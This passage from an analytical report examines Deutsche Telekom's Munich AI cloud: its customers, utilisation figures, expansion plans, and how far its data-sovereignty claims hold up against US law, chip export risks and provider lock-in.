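Perplexity, an American AI search company, planned to use the cloud for inference, with models running on GPUs in Munich to answer users' questions. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told Schindera that this would let Perplexity's inference be "sovereign within Germany". But T-Systems did not include Perplexity in its June or November list. Neither list was complete, so Perplexity may still be a customer, but there seems to be no public evidence that the service started.

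ServiceNow's software automates routine office work. When an employee reports a broken scanner, it can open a case, suggest a solution and pass the case to a technician if that fails. T-Systems sells the software for IT, customer service and human resources, together with advice, installation and operation. Abolhassan told Langkamp that the software runs on T Cloud, which consists mainly of ordinary servers. Some of its AI functions may use the Munich GPUs, but he did not say so.

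T-Systems later called ServiceNow a "founding partner" of the Munich cloud, along with SAP and Siemens. The label is generous, because Schindera did not name ServiceNow as a partner in November 2025, and T-Systems announced ServiceNow's role four weeks after the opening.

Currenta is the least explained of the reported users. It operates chemical industry parks in the Rhineland, supplying energy and disposing of waste for the companies there. It could use AI to forecast steam demand or find failing pumps, but Bernhard's article gave only its name.

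### From a third in use to sold out

Telekom's published figures for how full the cloud is do not all measure the same thing. At the opening in February 2026, customers were using over a third of the capacity, although the computer rooms were still unfinished. In April, Höttges told shareholders that the site was 40 percent utilised, according to MarketBeat's *Deutsche Telekom AGM* (2026).

In May he said that the B200 chips were sold out, while the RTX PROs had reached about 40 percent after three months, according to MarketBeat's *Deutsche Telekom Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). TelecomTV's *DT CEO* (2026) quoted him from the same round of results as saying that the Blackwell chips were "fully utilised", by which he must have meant the B200s.

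The figure then seemed to fall, as an investor news item in September put the whole cloud at just over 60 percent. In November Abolhassan said "we are sold out", and *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a report by the news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, described the first stage as fully utilised.

The May and September figures fit together if one counts chips that customers had booked and the other counts chips that were working. The calculation below uses the estimated split between the chip types and assumes that customers used their booked chips 73 percent of the time:

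| | B200 | RTX PRO | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 7,168 | 2,832 | 10,000 |
| Booked in May | 7,168 | 1,133 | 8,301 (83%) |
| Working at an average moment | 5,233 | 827 | 6,060 (61%) |

Customers could well leave 27 percent of their booked time unused, since they need time to prepare data, fix programs and study results. Or T-Systems may have switched on more machines over the summer, which would lower the percentage even if bookings grew. The 40 percent for the RTX PROs could also be a mistake, because MarketBeat used software to write both of its summaries, and the same number appeared in April for the whole site.

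If "60 percent" in September and "sold out" in November both referred to bookings, customers must have booked almost 4,000 more GPUs in about two months. One or two very large contracts could explain that, but it seems more likely that the September figure measured use and Abolhassan was talking about sales.

Bookings determine how much capacity is left for a manufacturer that wants to rent, because it cannot use chips that another customer has reserved, even if they sit idle. Telekom also earns its money from bookings. But to judge how much work the cloud does, outsiders would need the number of GPU-hours customers used, which Telekom does not appear to have published.

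### The expansion

Telekom began considering doubling the site in May, when only the B200s were sold out. Around the start of June, Höttges announced a plan to double the number of Nvidia processors from 10,000 to 20,000. In September, Maximilian Ahrens, the head of Telekom's digital unit T-Digital, said that there was "real demand" and that the expansion was continuing, according to Deutsche Telekom's *digital x 2026* (2026).

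In the formal announcement on 9 November, Telekom still promised to double the number of chips, for nearly €250 million, but left out the exact figure it had given in June.

The price makes the number of new chips harder to estimate. If there are 10,000, €250 million comes to €25,000 per chip, compared with about €100,000 in the first stage. Some of the difference is because the building, the network and much of the software are already there. But €25,000 seems low for a B300 with its share of a server, the cooling and the installation. If Nvidia pays for the chips again, as it reportedly did in the first stage, the €250 million may be only Telekom's part of the cost. Otherwise, Telekom may be buying fewer than 10,000 chips, which would also fit the planned 20 megawatts better.

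Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said at the announcement that the site would in future also use chips from Sparxity, a start-up in Dresden, but dpa did not report how many or when.

According to Höttges, the expansion will fill the Tucherpark site, and Telekom is already planning a third step. Abolhassan said he had enough prospective customers to equip another six or seven floors. Those customers have not signed anything, and he had a reason to sound confident on the day Telekom announced more investment in the site. He also said that money, land and even electricity were available, but that everyone who offered them wanted to know whether Telekom could find enough customers to pay for the machines.

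Höttges applied the same test to the proposed EU gigafactory, which could be many times larger than the Munich site. He said that under the EU's tender an operator could reach at most 10 to 15 percent utilisation and would have to reserve 60 percent of the capacity for the public sector. Telekom's investors could not finance that. Telekom is confident enough to double its 10,000-chip site in Munich, but it does not assume that German industry would fill a site with 100,000 chips.

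### The cards that are harder to sell

In November, Abolhassan described some of the cards as harder to sell and needing more explanation. These were almost certainly the RTX PROs. The figures from May also suggest this. If there are about 2,800 RTX PROs, about 1,700 had no customer after three months.

Customers took the chips for training large models first and were slower to take the RTX PRO, the chip for virtual factories and robot simulation, which are the most visibly industrial uses.

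Weak demand for graphics is only one possible reason. Another is that much of the software that would use the cards was not ready when the cloud opened. T-Systems had yet to add Siemens's Digital Twin Composer, and it announced EDAG's factory platform only in April. Companies that want to train a language model usually have their program and text already and can start as soon as they get the chips, but a manufacturer that wants a digital twin first has to prepare a model of its factory hall, so it may not need graphics chips until a year after it first talks to T-Systems.

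The RTX PRO cards can also run language models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes in 8-bit form, which fits in a single card's 96 gigabytes of memory. T-Systems could therefore offer the cards for running assistants and purchasing agents, which do not need the fast links between B200s. Customers running these would use the cards' capacity without adding any demand for graphics.

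The expansion is the clearest sign of what Telekom expects to sell. The only GPUs Telekom has announced for it are B300s, which suit companies that train or run large AI models. Some of these are industrial companies, such as Agile Robots and PhysicsX, but the new hardware does not help planners who want to render a factory.

Telekom does not appear to have published what share of the cloud's use is industrial, and counting the named users gives a rough picture at best. Of the eight users in Bernhard's article, Siemens, Daimler Truck and Agile Robots make physical products, Currenta serves the chemical industry, and PhysicsX and Wandelbots sell software to manufacturers. Only Noxtua and Soofi are clearly outside industry, and Soofi also aims at industrial applications. But Soofi alone could be using more GPUs than several of the others together, so having six industrial users out of eight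 does not imply that industry uses three quarters of the computing.

### Smaller firms need more than chips

No ordinary mid-sized manufacturer appears among the reported users, although Telekom has courted such firms since 2025. Abolhassan attributed this to their need for advice, saying that it is not easy to build an industrial application from a foundation model. T-Systems keeps 40 ready-trained models at the site and wants to help customers choose among them. Deutsche Telekom also said in September that it would tailor its cloud services more closely to mid-sized firms.

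Specialist advice can easily cost more than the computing. Training the pump maker's bearing model takes 78 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 5,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed €4 per GPU-hour, that would cost about €20,000. Thirty days of a specialist's help at €1,500 a day would cost €45,000, and the company's own staff would still have to sort the repair reports. Halving the GPU-hour price would cut the total bill by only about 15 percent.

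The pump maker can avoid most of this work if another company has already built the application. Through SupplyOn, its purchasing staff could use the Munich GPUs without knowing anything about them, and the cost of development would be spread over many customers. Siemens's simulation service and EDAG's packages follow the same idea. If this approach succeeds, small manufacturers may account for much of the cloud's work even though hardly any appear on T-Systems' customer list.

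## How keeping data in Europe was offered, and how far it reaches

A manufacturer that rents the Munich GPUs itself, or uses them through a supplier such as Siemens, puts its drawings, prices or robot recordings on machines that other companies run. To reassure customers, Telekom promises that the data stays in Europe and under European control.

### What Telekom promises

In the June 2026 SupplyOn announcement on WebWire, T-Systems called the cloud compliant with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and "resistant to the U.S. CLOUD Act". That 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction, wherever those providers store it. On its product page, T-Systems promises to process data in a German data centre under German and European law. According to *Quantum leap in German AI* (2026), Telekom said that the data never leaves Germany and that European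 employees administer it. In a sales flyer, T-Systems (2025) described itself as a European provider that "guarantees maximum sovereignty".

Some of these promises are much wider than others. T-Systems told SupplyOn's customers that all AI processing takes place in Munich, but SupplyOn's network has members in more than 100 countries, so a comparison of bids computed in Munich may go to a buyer in Mexico. The promised jurisdiction also varies. According to heise online, the services fall under German jurisdiction alone, while GTAI's *Giant Data Center Up and Running in Munich* (2026) mentioned EU jurisdiction. "European employees" could mean staff in Munich, staff in another European country or a contractor's staff.

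| Promise | Where Telekom makes it | What a customer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| All AI processing in Munich | Press release about SupplyOn | A list of every place that stores or processes data, including backups |
| Data never leaves Germany, European staff | Statements at the opening | A list of subcontractors and the countries their staff work from |
| German and European law | Product page | A duty to challenge foreign orders and, where legal, to report them |
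| GDPR compliance | Product page and press release | A data processing agreement and an audit report |
| Resistance to the CLOUD Act | Press release | A legal opinion that covers T-Mobile US |
| "Maximum sovereignty" | Sales flyer | A definition |

GDPR compliance is the least distinctive promise, since every cloud provider in the EU has to obey the law. The GDPR also protects only personal data, so it does not cover the design of an unreleased car. To protect that design, a manufacturer has to rely on its contract, trade secret law and the EU's Data Act. The Data Act has applied since September 2025 and requires cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data where such access would break European law.

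All the promises in the table come from publicity. T-Systems does not appear to have published a standard contract, an audit report or a security certificate for the Munich cloud, though it may show these to customers on request.

More is public about the other T Cloud services, but the two examples here are not evidence about Munich. According to Deutsche Telekom (2026), T Cloud Public joined a framework agreement in May 2026 that lets German authorities order under fixed conditions. ServiceNow has certified T-Systems to run its software, but this is a supplier approving a partner, not an independent audit.

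Deutsche Telekom wrote in *Medienbriefing Digitale Souveränität*, material for journalists at its Digital X fair in September 2026, that a label of origin is not enough and that sovereignty has to be built into contracts, technical design and operating rights. The analyst firm CCS Insight made a similar point about the whole market in its comment *T Cloud Public*, predicting success for providers that make sovereignty "verifiable, not just reassuring".

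It helps to separate three risks that the word "sovereign" tends to merge:

| Risk | Does a German operator in Munich help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign authority obtains the data | Yes, considerably | Encryption keys that only the customer holds |
| US rules cut off chips, updates or licences | Hardly | A second chip supplier and software that runs on both |
| The customer cannot move to another provider | Only a little, through European law | Open formats and a move that the customer has rehearsed |

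### Telekom's three levels, layer by layer

At the Hanover trade fair in April 2026, Deutsche Telekom distinguished three levels of sovereignty and advised companies to choose a level based on how sensitive their data is. **Data sovereignty** means customers keep full control of their data and the provider processes it under European rules. **Operational sovereignty** means the provider runs the systems from its own European data centres, with clear rules about who may enter or log in. **Technological sovereignty** means depending less on non-European suppliers and having alternatives to them.

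Telekom did not state which levels the Munich cloud reaches. The answer differs for each part of it:

| Layer | Data | Operations | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Strong, in Munich | Strong, a European firm leases and equips it | Few foreign dependencies |
| Operator | Strong, apart from Telekom's US ties | Strong, T-Systems with Polarise | Mostly its own or open software |
| Chips | Strong, they compute in Munich | Strong while they work | Weak, American design and Taiwanese manufacture |
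| Nvidia software | Depends on what it reports to Nvidia | Partial, updates come from Nvidia | Weak, tied to Nvidia's chips |
| SAP and Siemens applications | Depends on where each one runs | Depends on who runs each one | Strong, but many simulations need Nvidia's software |
| ServiceNow | Fairly strong, T-Systems holds the data | Fairly strong, T-Systems runs it | Weak, American software |
| Perplexity | Weak, an American company controls it | Weak | Weak |

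RCR Wireless' *What Deutsche Telekom's AI factory reveals about Europe's digital independence*, an analysis by technology strategist Vish Nandlall, reaches similar conclusions using five categories instead of three. It rates data, operations and platform as "strong" and calls the chips the critical gap. Nandlall argues that no AI data centre in Europe could currently do better, because no European company makes a comparable GPU.

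Polarise leases the building that houses the Munich cloud and, according to heise online, installs and operates the hardware. Nvidia reportedly pays for the chips. Yet a factsheet by Deutsche Telekom (2026) describes the cloud as "owned and operated by Telekom". A carmaker should therefore check that T-Systems' access rules also bind Polarise's technicians, and that Nvidia's stake gives it no right to inspect or remove a server that still holds customers' data.

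T-Systems schedules jobs with Nvidia's Run:ai, which Nvidia offers in two forms. An operator can run all of it in its own data centre or use a central console that Nvidia hosts. With the hosted console, the drawings would stay in Munich but information about the jobs would not. Even a job name such as "SUV_2029_rear_end_v14" could reveal a carmaker's plans to a competitor. T-Systems does not appear to have said which form it uses.

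ServiceNow and Perplexity are both American, but the location helps them to different degrees. T-Systems runs ServiceNow's software on its own servers, so ServiceNow need not have access to customers' data. Telekom concedes in its briefing that the software remains American. Perplexity planned to run its own service on rented GPUs, so it would control its users' questions and answers. A US court could order it to hand them over even if they had never left Munich.

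### How a US order would work

The most useful legal analysis is an opinion that the University of Cologne wrote for Germany's interior ministry in March 2025, according to ayedo's *US Access to Cloud Data*. The opinion covers US law in general and does not assess Telekom, so applying it to the Munich cloud takes some inference.

The CLOUD Act amended an older law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. For a US order to produce a carmaker's files from Munich, four conditions would have to hold:

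1. The recipient provides communication services, or offers storage or computing to the public. T-Systems does. An airline that runs a website for its own passengers does not offer computing to the public in this sense.
2. A US court has jurisdiction over the recipient.
3. The data is in the recipient's "possession, custody, or control". It makes no difference where the servers are.
4. The recipient cannot successfully challenge the order.

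Investigators usually need a judge's approval to obtain the contents of files. The Swiss government's *Bericht zum US Cloud Act* explains that the law is meant to help them with serious crimes. The law does not allow an American carmaker to ask the FBI for a German competitor's drawings.

**Control** is the condition that matters most for cloud providers. Some US courts ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain a document, while others ask whether it can obtain the document in practice. In 1959 an appeals court decided that a bank had enough control over records at a foreign branch to produce them for the government if an officer could have them sent to head office for any business purpose. By the same reasoning, an American parent company normally controls the data of its German subsidiary.

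Microsoft fought the US government over a similar point when investigators wanted emails from its Irish subsidiary's servers. Congress ended the dispute by passing the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled.

The law also lets a provider object if an order would force it to break another country's law. But this right covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, and when the Cologne lawyers wrote their opinion, only Britain and Australia had done so. A German provider could still ask the court to weigh the two countries' interests. A US bank tried this in 1968 over records in Germany. The court considered, among other factors, how important the matter was to each country and how much hardship the bank would suffer. It ordered the bank to comply because the bank risked only claims for damages under German law, not punishment.

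### What the stake in T-Mobile US changes

In a white paper on using the cloud, Deutsche Telekom says the CLOUD Act requires American cloud providers to hand over data wherever they store it. T-Systems is not an American provider, which is presumably why it calls the Munich cloud resistant. However, the Cologne lawyers found that foreign companies can also fall under US jurisdiction if they have enough contact with the country. Deutsche Telekom owns just over 54 percent of T-Mobile US, according to trend's *Deutsche Telekom* (2026).

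If US prosecutors ordered T-Mobile US to hand over a carmaker's files, the order would probably fail. T-Mobile US is a subsidiary of Telekom, and nobody there can normally instruct T-Systems to release a customer's data. This would change if T-Mobile US employees had accounts on the Munich systems, for example because T-Mobile US and T-Systems shared an administration team.

Deutsche Telekom itself can instruct T-Systems, so an order to the parent company would meet the control condition. The prosecutors would then have to show that a US court has jurisdiction over Telekom. In the best-known precedent, an Argentine citizen sued the German carmaker Daimler in California over its Argentine subsidiary's alleged part in human rights abuses under the military dictatorship. The Supreme Court decided in 2014 that California's courts could not hear the case, even though a Daimler subsidiary sold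 cars there. By this standard, owning T-Mobile US would not be enough to bring all of Telekom's business before American courts.

Much weaker contacts can be enough if a case arises directly from them. In 2018 a US appeals court allowed an American company to sue Scrutinizer, a small German software firm with no office or staff in the United States. Scrutinizer had an English website and 156 US customers, who had paid it just under $200,000. T-Systems advertises the Munich cloud on a page for US visitors, with a note directing other visitors to their local site. US authorities could therefore find it easier to obtain the files of an American company that rented GPUs in Munich than those of a German carmaker.

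These precedents come from civil lawsuits. No US court appears to have decided how far they apply when a criminal investigator demands a German cloud customer's data.

Telekom also has more to lose in a dispute with the United States than most German providers. The Cologne lawyers found it hard to imagine how the United States would enforce an order against a company with no ties to the country, but Telekom's most valuable holding is T-Mobile US, so US authorities would have plenty of assets from which to collect a fine. Telekom might comply with a doubtful order to avoid such a dispute, or it might fight hard to protect its reputation as a European provider.

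"Resistant" is a fair word if it means the data is harder to reach than at an American provider. RCR Wireless goes too far in calling the CLOUD Act risk "eliminated", and its analysis does not discuss T-Mobile US. Telekom does not appear to have explained publicly how its claim fits with the stake.

The answer could also change with Telekom's structure. In 2026 Telekom considered merging with T-Mobile US. The merger would have reduced the German state's share below the level needed to block major decisions, according to *T-Mobile's Gopalan turns to home internet and AI after a 25% slide* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to trend, Bloomberg reported in October that Telekom had shelved the plan but might return to it. If a merged company had its legal seat or headquarters in the United States, the Daimler precedent would no longer protect it. A customer signing a multi-year contract could ask for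 the right to leave if the ownership of T-Systems or its parent changes.

When a carmaker sells in the United States, US prosecutors often find it simpler to demand files from the carmaker than from its cloud provider. If they suspected it of cheating in emissions tests, for example, they could demand the files from the carmaker because it controls them wherever they are stored. A German cloud protects mainly against orders that go to the provider, perhaps without the customer's knowledge.

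Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US intelligence agencies could also require providers to help them collect information about foreigners abroad, without a judge's approval for each target. Congress extended the definition of a provider in 2024, mainly to include data centres. For servers outside the United States, the Cologne lawyers again considered control decisive. A 1981 presidential order also allows US agencies to collect data abroad without the provider's help, for instance by exploiting security flaws. Storing data in Munich doesn't prevent this, so the customer depends on how well T-Systems secures its machines.

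### Chips, updates and licences

Nvidia designs the Munich chips in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and US export rules apply to them. If the US government stopped deliveries, the installed chips would keep working, but T-Systems could not replace broken ones or buy newer models. If three percent of the 10,000 GPUs failed each year, about 9,100 would still work after three years. The planned expansion would be at risk sooner, because Telekom needs the B300 chips to take on new customers.

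Software could become a problem sooner, because a data centre that runs other companies' jobs cannot go long without security updates. Without its Nvidia AI Enterprise subscription, T-Systems would lose those updates, support and perhaps the right to use the programs.

RCR Wireless considers a ban on exports to Germany unlikely, because Germany is a NATO member and protests from allies helped to stop a January 2025 US plan for chip quotas. But the US has the legal means to impose such restrictions, and a German customer has no influence over them. Telekom's factsheet promises "Hyperscaler power without dependency" and mentions Nvidia's technology in the same line, but the promise is wrong for the chips, because the US could restrict their export.

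A provider can also switch off a service that does not depend on chip deliveries. After the US government imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in 2025, the prosecutor reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied cutting off the court. A German operator helps protect against this, because T-Systems decides who can use the Munich servers and American sanctions bind it less directly than Microsoft.

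Germany's digital minister presented the planned chips from the Dresden start-up Sparxity as a way to strengthen technological sovereignty, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported. On 10 November, the day after the minister spoke, Sparxity (2026) announced that it had completed a funding round, bringing its total funding to $90 million. Sparxity was previously called SpiNNcloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M*). Under that name it built computers loosely modelled on the brain, whose many small processors save energy by working only when a signal reaches them.

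Sparxity's chips will not replace Nvidia's soon. Telekom is spending roughly three times as much on the Munich expansion as Sparxity has ever raised. Developers would have to rewrite software that relies on Nvidia's CUDA, so Siemens's airflow solver would stay on Nvidia's chips. A more realistic first workload would be an AI model adapted to Sparxity's chips, such as one that checks photographs of weld seams. T-Systems could learn to run a second kind of chip with even a few racks, but they would not keep the other customers' jobs going if Nvidia's deliveries stopped. Sparxity may also depend on foreign factories and design software.

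RCR Wireless mentions other European projects, but none is close to a replacement. SiPearl's Rhea1 is an ordinary processor for supercomputers, and TSMC makes it too. The EU supports the DARE project with €240 million to develop new processors, but commercial products are years away.

### Moving to another provider

A customer can also become dependent on a European provider. Deutsche Telekom reports that 59 percent of companies in a survey by Bitkom, a German industry association, named being tied to one provider as the biggest obstacle to changing clouds.

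Moving a simulation from Munich to another cloud with Nvidia chips should be fairly easy, because the same programs run there. Downloading 20 terabytes of results would take a few hours over a fast line. Being able to use the same hardware elsewhere makes customers less dependent on T-Systems but no less dependent on Nvidia.

The Data Act gives customers some rights when they change clouds. In its published terms for T Cloud Public, T-Systems asks for at least 30 days' notice before a move, then allows 30 days to complete it and does not charge for the outgoing data. Similar terms should apply in Munich because the act covers most cloud services. A carmaker that has reserved 64 GPUs for two years would also need to find out whether it has to keep paying for them after it leaves.

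Applications are harder to move than files. If a manufacturer has connected its bearing model to its maintenance records with SAP's tools, it has to rebuild that connection elsewhere or keep using SAP. Leaving Nvidia altogether would be harder still. According to RCR Wireless, developers can increasingly move AI training to other chips, such as AMD's, but industrial simulation programs would take years to move.

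A company can find out how dependent it is on T-Systems by running one typical job with another provider each year. If this takes its engineers two days, the company can credibly threaten to leave when T-Systems raises the price. If it takes them six months, the company should look for the cause before renewing the contract.

### An unreleased car in Munich

Suppose a carmaker wants to simulate the airflow around an SUV it will present in two years. Its engineers send the shape to Munich over an encrypted connection, so anyone who intercepts the data can't read it. Once T-Systems stores the file, the carmaker's protection depends mainly on who holds the encryption key.

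If T-Systems encrypts its drives and keeps the key, a technician who takes home a failed drive cannot read it. But T-Systems' administrators can still open the file, and a court with jurisdiction over T-Systems can demand it in readable form. If the carmaker keeps the key on its own computers, T-Systems cannot read the file it stores. According to the Universität zu Köln, a provider in that position probably lacks the control that the US law requires.

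This protection lapses while a simulation runs, because the solver cannot calculate with an encrypted shape. The carmaker has to release the key when a job starts, and the shape is then readable in the server's memory. If the file stays in Munich for 90 days and the carmaker runs 12 simulations of 5.5 hours each, the shape is readable for 66 of 2,160 hours, or about three percent of the time. An administrator with enough access could copy it during those hours.

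Nvidia's newer chips can reduce that risk with a technique called confidential computing. The chip shields the job's data from the server's administrators, and the carmaker's computer releases the key only after the chip has proved that it is genuine and running approved software. The proof relies on Nvidia's certificates, so the carmaker shifts some of its trust from T-Systems to Nvidia. T-Systems does not appear to advertise this option for the Munich cloud.

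Technical support is the easiest way for data to leave Munich without anyone intending it. If the solver crashes, Siemens's support team may ask for the input file, or a technician may send Nvidia a copy of the server's memory to find the fault. Either could contain the SUV's whole surface. Once the copy is on Nvidia's computers in California, US authorities can demand it there, even if the original stays in Munich. The carmaker could insist on approving every transfer. It could also reproduce the crash with DrivAer, the public test car, and send those files instead.

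Access logs would show the carmaker who opened the file, when and from which country. They cannot prevent a copy, but they let the carmaker check the promise about European employees. They are much more useful if T-Systems sends each entry to the carmaker immediately, because an administrator could otherwise delete the evidence. If the carmaker holds its own key, its key server also records every request for the key in a log that T-Systems cannot change. A request at 3 a.m. with no job scheduled would be a clear warning.

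When the project ends, the carmaker deletes the file, but copies may remain in backups, in the solver's saved states and on the drives inside the servers. If the carmaker has encrypted all of them with its own key, it can make them useless at once by destroying the key. Otherwise it has to trust T-Systems to find and wipe them. It also has to remember any surrogate model it trained on the SUV. The model does not contain the original file, but someone could use it to work out a good deal about the car's shape and performance.

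All these measures take time and money. The carmaker has to keep its key server running day and night, because no job can start without it, and it cannot recover its data if it loses the key. For a simulation of a car that is already on sale, ordinary encryption by T-Systems would be enough.

### The American alternatives

American cloud companies also sell services that they call sovereign. Amazon, for example, operates a separate European cloud from Brandenburg, near Berlin, through German subsidiaries. This keeps the data in Germany and puts local staff in charge. But as the Cologne lawyers explained, a US court can order an American parent to obtain data from its subsidiary if the parent is able to. They doubted that a US provider could avoid this by cutting off its own access to the data, because American courts can punish a company that makes itself unable to preserve evidence. The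 Munich cloud has a legal advantage over these services, even though Deutsche Telekom's group includes T-Mobile US.

The advantage is much smaller where an independent European company runs American technology. In France, a company controlled by the defence group Thales runs Google's cloud software, much as T-Systems runs ServiceNow's. The operator controls the data, but an American supplier controls the updates. The Munich cloud divides the roles in the same way, with Nvidia as the supplier. France's cybersecurity agency offers a certificate, SecNumCloud, whose requirements include protection against non-European law. An outside check like this would make T-Systems' claim about the CLOUD Act much more convincing.

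American providers usually offer a wider choice of software and more data centres. In the Bitkom survey, 85 percent of companies considered Germany too dependent on US clouds, but 43 percent saw no equivalent European offer for their needs. Only 37 percent would accept drawbacks such as higher costs or fewer functions for a cloud run exclusively in Germany with special protection against foreign access. A manufacturer could use both, keeping its public website and spare parts catalogue with an American provider and sending only the data for the unreleased SUV to Munich.
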